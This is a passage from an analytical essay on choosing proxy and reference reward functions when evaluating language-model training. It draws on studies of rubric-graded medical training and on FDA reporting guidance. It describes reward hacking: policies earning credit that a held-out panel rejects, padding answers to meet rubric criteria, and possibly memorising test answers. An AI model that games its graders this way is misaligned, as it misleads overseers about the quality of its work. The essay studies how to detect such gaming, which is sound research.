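A better argument is that outcomes are harder to fake. A policy can learn to write text that impresses any judge who reads it, but describing code as robust doesn't stop a server from crashing. This advantage is limited, because a policy optimized for recorded recoveries might learn to discourage patients from reporting that they are still ill. *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance* (Gottfredson, 1991) lists "susceptibility to compromise", meaning a loss of validity or reliability with extensive use, among the five things to compare when choosing between criteria.

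One way to stop the regress is to choose an outcome that both sides accept. Suppose one team defends A, another defends B, and they agree beforehand to favor whichever better predicts recovery within 30 days. If A does, B's defenders have a reason to concede, even if they don't think A or recovery within 30 days is the true objective. The National Research Council says that what a validity study implies depends "first and foremost on the validity and acceptance of the criterion measure itself". But the agreement binds only the people who made it, so a patient who cares more about avoiding side effects can reject the result. The teams may also find no outcome that they both accept.

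The developer can also use several outcomes. If A predicts recovery, readmission to hospital and survival better than B does, she can take A as the reference without deciding which outcome matters most. She does have to decide how much each outcome matters if A predicts some better and B predicts others better. Suppose A correlates 0.8 with recovery and 0.5 with patients' satisfaction, while B correlates 0.6 and 0.7. If she standardizes the two outcomes and averages them with equal weights, A and B predict the average equally well. Slightly more weight on recovery makes A the reference, and slightly more on satisfaction makes it B. The weighted average is another scoring function, and she has to justify its weights too.

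Gottfredson reviews the debate among personnel psychologists over whether to combine criteria or keep them separate. She concludes that choosing a criterion is ultimately a judgment about how much the organization values different kinds of performance. Other people may judge differently, because several groups use measures of performance and each may want something different from them (Austin and Villanova, *The Criterion Problem*, 1992).

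It seems best, then, to admit that the designers choose the outcome by endorsing it. The predictive rule is still more useful than endorsing A or B directly, because people who agree that patients should recover may not know which judge's scores predict recovery, or may be mistaken about it. Designers who have read 40 disputed answers and sided with B in 30 of them could still learn that patients did better when they followed the answers A preferred. If the designers endorse recovery more firmly than their own reading of the answers, they should make A the reference.

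The rule helps least when the only later outcome is another opinion. A developer with two judges of short stories could wait a year, ask readers which stories they still admire, and see which judge better predicted their answers. But a critic who thinks readers admire the wrong stories would have no more reason to accept the readers' verdict than either judge's.

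## Deciding when the grounds conflict, and reporting the choice

A developer who applies several grounds to the same two functions can get different answers. The table covers three kinds of pair. Each entry is the function that counts as the proxy on that ground, and "neither" means that the ground gives no reason to choose.

| Ground | Small reward model trained on a large one's labels | Two reward models trained on the same data | Cheap exact check and expensive AI panel |
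|---|---|---|---|
| The scores alone | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| How the functions were made | Small model | Neither | Neither |
| Which one is optimized | Small model | Whichever drives the run | Whichever drives the run |
| Which one is cheaper | Small model | Neither | Check |
| Which one the designers endorse | Usually the small model | Usually neither | Usually the panel |
| Which one better predicts outcomes | Usually the small model | Usually neither | Panel |

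When Gao and colleagues optimized policies against small copies of a large reward model, the copy was the proxy on almost every ground. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a team usually trains a small copy to have something that takes little compute to optimize against, so the entries for origin, cost and optimization all follow from one decision. On prediction, the source could still be the proxy, since a copy sometimes predicts better than its source.

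If two reward models are the same size and were trained on the same data, the only ground that helps is which one the developer optimizes, and that model is the proxy for that run.

The grounds conflict in the following comparison of an exact check with an AI panel. Suppose a policy writes programs that convert drug doses between units. The check runs each program on 200 conversions with known answers, at almost no cost, while a panel of three large models reads the code and grades it. The check costs less, which makes it the proxy. But it probably predicts better whether the program will give correct doses in a hospital, which makes the panel the proxy. If the developer trains on the check, she has a second reason to call it the proxy, because the policy may learn to write programs that store the 200 answers. She can resolve the conflict by training on 150 of the conversions and holding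 out the other 50. Those 50 make a good reference even though they cost almost nothing, because they are exact and the policy never trains on them.

Cost and prediction can also conflict when the cheaper function is inexact. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with Jev Choice, a cheaper grader. On RiceChem, a set of chemistry answers, two of the three language models were about 4 percentage points less accurate than Jev Choice, and the third was about equal. On HealthBench, one of the language models was 6.2 points less accurate, though the 95% interval ran from 0.5 to 11.8. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families tracked human raters better than one large judge did.

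### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

A May 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI contains two disagreements, one much easier to settle than the other. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, on medical and science questions with rubrics. For each subject, they ran the training twice with identical settings, except that GPT-4o-mini marked the rubric criteria in one run and gpt-oss-120b marked them in the other. They compared both graders with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which they call "a stronger reference, not ground truth". On answers from the model before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% in both subjects.

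The panel marked the same answers by the same rubrics, so any gap between its scores and the training scores came from the judges. To see how much of the learning was exploitation, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}.$$

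Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the training judge newly credits the criterion and 0 otherwise, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it and 0 otherwise.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in the weak medical run, about two-thirds of the new credit went to criteria that no panel member marked as met. The medical rate rose about as much when the team repeated the weak run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

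Even so, the panel's score stayed above its starting value in the weak medical run. It rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and had slipped to 0.36 by step 450, which is a shortfall.

As an outside check, the team tested both medical runs on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, with GPT-4.1 grading the answers against physicians' rubrics. The untrained model scored 0.214. The weak run peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and ended at 0.277, while the strong run ended at 0.316. The paper reports that the weak run lost 25% of its earlier gain, but these scores give about 19%. The results support the panel's account of when the weak run stopped improving.

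A measurement that needs no judge also supports the panel's score. The team generated answers with the rubric in the policy's prompt, then compared the probabilities the policy gave those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as training teaches the policy to write such answers unprompted. Within each run, the difference tracked the panel's score with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and it stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's score peaked.

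Every ground that applies makes GPT-4o-mini the proxy and the panel the reference. GPT-4o-mini drove the training, costs less and had the team's distrust. It also matched human experts less well. On about 3,200 expert pass/fail labels per subject, its agreement score was 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. (The measure is macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal weight, with a maximum of 100.)

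The case against gpt-oss-120b is weaker. It scored 80.2 and 80.1 on the same labels, so the experts' labels give no reason to prefer the panel. The panel is the reference for that run mainly because the team held it out. The experts also labelled answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo, not from the trained policies, so the comparison doesn't show whether gpt-oss-120b or the panel is right about the unusual answers that training produces.

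The panel's unanimity doesn't settle that either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics made AI judges agree more with one another but not with people. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. The mix was nearly the same for both training judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes. The most common mistake was crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. Since such different models share these mistakes, the panel might make them too, though its unanimous rejections matched the experts' fails about as well as its members' verdicts matched the experts' overall.

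### The same judges without a rubric

The harder disagreement is between two ways of using the same three models. The team took 500 medical prompts and compared the untrained model's answers with those of the model trained on gpt-oss-120b's grades. The three models compared the answers once by the rubric and once without it. Leaving out 68 prompts on which either method produced a tie, the majority verdicts were:

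| | Without the rubric: untrained model better | Without the rubric: trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| With the rubric: untrained model better | 51 | 8 |
| With the rubric: trained model better | 304 | 69 |

The trained model won on 373 of the 432 prompts when judged by the rubric, but the untrained model won on 355 when judged without it. The rubric-free judges' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose with training for completeness (4.56 to 5.63) but fell for factual correctness (4.85 to 4.00), conciseness (5.71 to 2.80) and overall quality (4.91 to 3.89).

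The rubrics' weighting is a likely explanation. About 90% of the weight goes to things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact or a safety warning, and under 9% to errors and other faults it should avoid. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the model met more of the criteria for what to include but slightly fewer of those for what to leave out. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational.

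We can now apply each ground to the rubric-based and rubric-free verdicts. The scores show only that the rubric-free rating fell below its starting level when training optimized rubric grades. Nobody in the study trained a policy on rubric-free verdicts, so we don't know how optimizing those would affect rubric grades. Neither function was made from the other, and they differ little in price because both use the same three models.

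The panel's rubric-based verdict is the proxy because training optimized for that rubric, even though the panel itself supplied no grades for training. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) relies on the same ground when it rescores its answers with two rubric-free judges "independent of the reward".

Endorsement gives the same result for this team. They describe the trained model's answers as worse and suggest adding criteria that penalize faults, so they would revise the rubric. However, they told their rubric-free judges to rate conciseness and to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A team writing for specialists who want every possibility listed might revise that instruction instead of the rubric.

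Prediction can't decide the matter yet, because no doctor or patient compared the two sets of answers. The experts' labels can be used to check how well the models mark criteria, but there is no equivalent check for the rubric-free verdicts. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which rubric grading correlated well with human judgment, which is weak evidence in the rubric's favor.

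Counting false claims is not a neutral way to settle the conflict, because the result depends on whether they are counted per answer or as a share of all claims. Answers to a given prompt that met more of the criteria for what to include tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.01). The data therefore support an objection to the rubric only if errors are counted per answer.

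The two verdicts needn't conflict for every policy. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they trained the same small model on rubric coverage alone. GPT-5.4, using Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free instructions, chose its answers over the untrained model's only 10.6% of the time on medical test questions. They then rewarded a weighted harmonic mean of coverage and precision, where precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. A harmonic mean stays low if either part is low, so the policy couldn't make up for padding by covering more criteria. The win rate rose to 68.0% with similar coverage. The new reward favors qualities that the judge's instructions also stress, so the 68.0% is a less independent check than the 10.6%.

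### Could only truth fix the roles?

Someone might argue that all these grounds are substitutes for knowing what good medical advice actually is, since the rubric is a proxy only if it stands in for that. On this view, until somebody knows what good advice is, the developer has two opinions about it and can't treat either as the reference.

Steiner would answer that there may be no such fact about what people value. A good reply is that Goodhart's law works as an impossibility argument, and anyone making such an argument should grant the other side as much as they can. The argument therefore assumes fixed true values as the best case, and shows that optimizing a proxy can go wrong even then. If there are no true values, the developer still has a problem, and it is harder or at least different.

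This reply preserves the usual arguments about Goodhart's law, but it doesn't support the view that only truth can determine which reward function is the proxy. If true values are just a generous assumption, a developer can take the warning seriously without believing in them. But she then needs another standard for judging whether an outcome has "gone wrong".

Neth's results show how little that something has to supply. Besides Compactness and Actual Balance, he considers a weaker condition, Minimal Balance. It holds if every state that is best under the wider function leaves some neglected feature above its minimum. It holds in his example with two features, whose best state has some of each, so maximizing the first feature, which drives the second to zero, must miss that state. The three conditions support different claims about harm, and they need different amounts of information from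 the wider function:

| Condition | What happens to the wider function when the narrower one is maximized | What the wider function must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal Balance | It ends below its best | Only which states are best |
| Actual Balance | It ends below its starting value | Only a ranking of states |
| Compactness | It can end below any chosen level, if a neglected feature can fall far enough | Scores, up to a choice of zero and unit |

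So a shortfall requires only a best state, and a fall below the start requires only a ranking, which can be partial. Suppose we replace the sum $s = x + y$ with $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which ranks all states the same way but always lies between 0 and 1. Maximizing $x$ from (3, 3) lowered the sum from 6 to 4.25, and it lowers the new score from 0.998 to 0.986. The score still falls, though by a very different amount. Compactness no longer holds, because the new function has a lower bound. None of this requires the wider function to be the true one.

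We usually judge language model policies by their average scores, but a ranking of answers doesn't determine averages. Suppose the base policy always writes answers that score 4, and a trained policy writes answers that score 0 half the time and 10 half the time. The trained policy has the higher average, 5. Taking the square root of every score keeps the ranking of answers, but the base policy now has the higher average, 2 against about 1.6. A developer who trusts only the ranking can compare answers in pairs and report how often each policy wins. Here each wins half the time on either scale.

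### Is one ground basic?

Perhaps the grounds conflict because only one of them matters in itself and the others are signs of it. Endorsement is the strongest candidate. An outcome has authority only because somebody endorses it, and the fact that one function is easier to evaluate or was copied from another would matter only to someone who already trusted the other function.

But two equally accurate reward models trained on the same data are a counterexample. The designers have no preference between them, yet training on either one inflates its score and not the other's. The designers probably do endorse the general practice of reading results from a held-out score, but that endorsement is compatible with every choice in the table, so it can't resolve a conflict between them.

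Prediction is no better as the basic ground. gpt-oss-120b and the panel predicted the experts' labels about equally well, but it still made sense to judge the run by the panel, because the policy had spent hundreds of steps learning to score well with gpt-oss-120b.

### Roles that depend on the purpose

Which reward function is the proxy may also depend on what the developer wants to find out. To learn whether the policy learned to exploit its training judge, she needs a second judge that applies the same rubric, since changing the rubric would mix two effects. The rubric-based panel is then the right reference. But if she wants to know whether the answers got better as advice, she is partly asking whether the rubric is sound, and she can't find that out from a reference that assumes it is.

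The rubric-based panel can therefore be the reference for one question and grouped with the proxy for the other without contradiction. Similarly, HealthBench is a useful outside check on the training judge, but it also grades by rubrics, so its rising score in the strong run is only limited evidence of whether rubrics leave out something important.

The danger is that a developer picks the purpose after seeing the results. For example, a company whose model writes long answers could claim that its purpose had always been completeness. Writing the purpose down before training prevents this but doesn't make the purpose good. A patient can still object that completeness was the wrong goal.

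A purpose may also fail to single out a function. Both verdicts in the Mahmoud study are attempts to measure good medical advice, so that purpose alone won't decide between them. The developer still needs the other grounds, and the purpose determines which of them are relevant. For example, optimization matters a great deal when she asks whether a training gain is real, and price matters when she decides which judge to query 600,000 times.

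### Reporting disagreement without the labels

One could also drop "proxy" and "reference" and report how the two functions disagree. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends a similar practice for manufacturers comparing a new test with an older one that isn't a recognized reference standard. They should publish the full two-by-two table and report "agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity, which measure accuracy, because a disagreement between the tests doesn't show that the new one is wrong.

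In the guidance's example, 220 people take both tests:

| | Older test positive | Older test negative |
|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 40 | 5 |
| New test negative | 4 | 171 |

The new test is positive for 40 of the 44 people who test positive on the older one (90.9%), and the older test is positive for 40 of the 45 who test positive on the new one (88.9%). The counts in the table stay the same when the tests swap places, but even a figure called "agreement" changes, so the FDA recommends stating exactly which calculation was done.

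A developer should copy the table but not drop the labels altogether. She still has to decide whether to release the trained model, and she can't decide that from a neutral report alone. Such a report could also mislead, because a reader who learned only that the rubric-based and rubric-free verdicts differ on 312 of 432 prompts wouldn't know that training had rewarded one of them.

The FDA doesn't drop the labels either. It asks manufacturers to name their benchmark, explain why they chose it, and discuss its strengths and limitations. Its guidance defines a reference standard as "the best available method" for establishing whether someone has the condition. Opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators determine which method that is, so a test can be the reference standard even though everyone knows it sometimes errs.

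The guidance also warns against using a better test to recheck only the disagreements. In the example, the two tests agree on 211 people, but a reference standard shows that both are wrong about 7 of them, which retesting the nine disputed cases would not reveal. If the manufacturer "corrected" the table with the new results, agreement would appear to rise from 95.9% to 99.5%, and the FDA points out that even settling the disputed cases by coin flip would improve the figure. The revision test has the same limit, because designers see only disputed answers. It can identify which function they would correct, but to estimate how accurate either function is, the developer must also show them a sample of answers on which the functions agree.

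### A procedure for reporting the choice

The following steps keep the labels but let a reader see what depends on them:

1. Before training, write down the question that the comparison should answer, the exact version of the function that will serve as the reference, and the ground for choosing it.
2. Score the base policy and the trained policy with both functions. Publish all four averages, or the full table of wins, and include the ties.
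3. Run the two-way test if the budget allows. Each of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs took 16 H100 processors about a day and a half, so the reverse run would have been a noticeable expense but not an impossible one. If only one direction is affordable, say that the other is untested.
4. Ask people to judge some of the trained policy's answers, including answers on which the two functions agree.
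5. Swap the roles and list which conclusions change.
6. State each conclusion relative to the reference.

Swapping the roles takes no new experiments, and it is probably the most informative step for its price. For the medical runs in the Mahmoud study it gives:

| Conclusion | Rubric-free verdict as reference | Rubric-based verdict as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Training on gpt-oss-120b's grades improved the model | No | Yes |
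| The answers became more complete | Yes | Yes |
| Gpt-oss-120b was a better training judge than GPT-4o-mini | Yes | Yes |
| What to revise first | The rubric | The instructions for rubric-free judging |

The strong training judge gave better results by both measures. GPT-5.4's rubric-free rating of overall quality fell by 2.26 points in the weak run and 0.95 in the strong one, and the panel's rubric scores were also better for the strong run. A developer can therefore choose between the two judges without deciding which verdict is the reference, but would have to decide that to choose between the trained and untrained models.

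Ordinary verbs can imply that one judge is right, even when the writer denies it. Yang and colleagues say that their gold judge is not ground truth, but they describe the gap between the judges as "how much the proxy overrates the policy". The phrase "how much higher the training judge scores the policy than the held-out judge does" is clumsier, but it describes only what they measured.

A bad report of the Mahmoud result would be: "Training on the rubric made the model's medical advice worse, and the rubric score hid the damage." A better one would be: "Three judges comparing answers without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 355 of 432 medical prompts. We use these judgments as the reference because training did not reward them. When the same judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 373 prompts. If we used those judgments as the reference, we would report an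 improvement."
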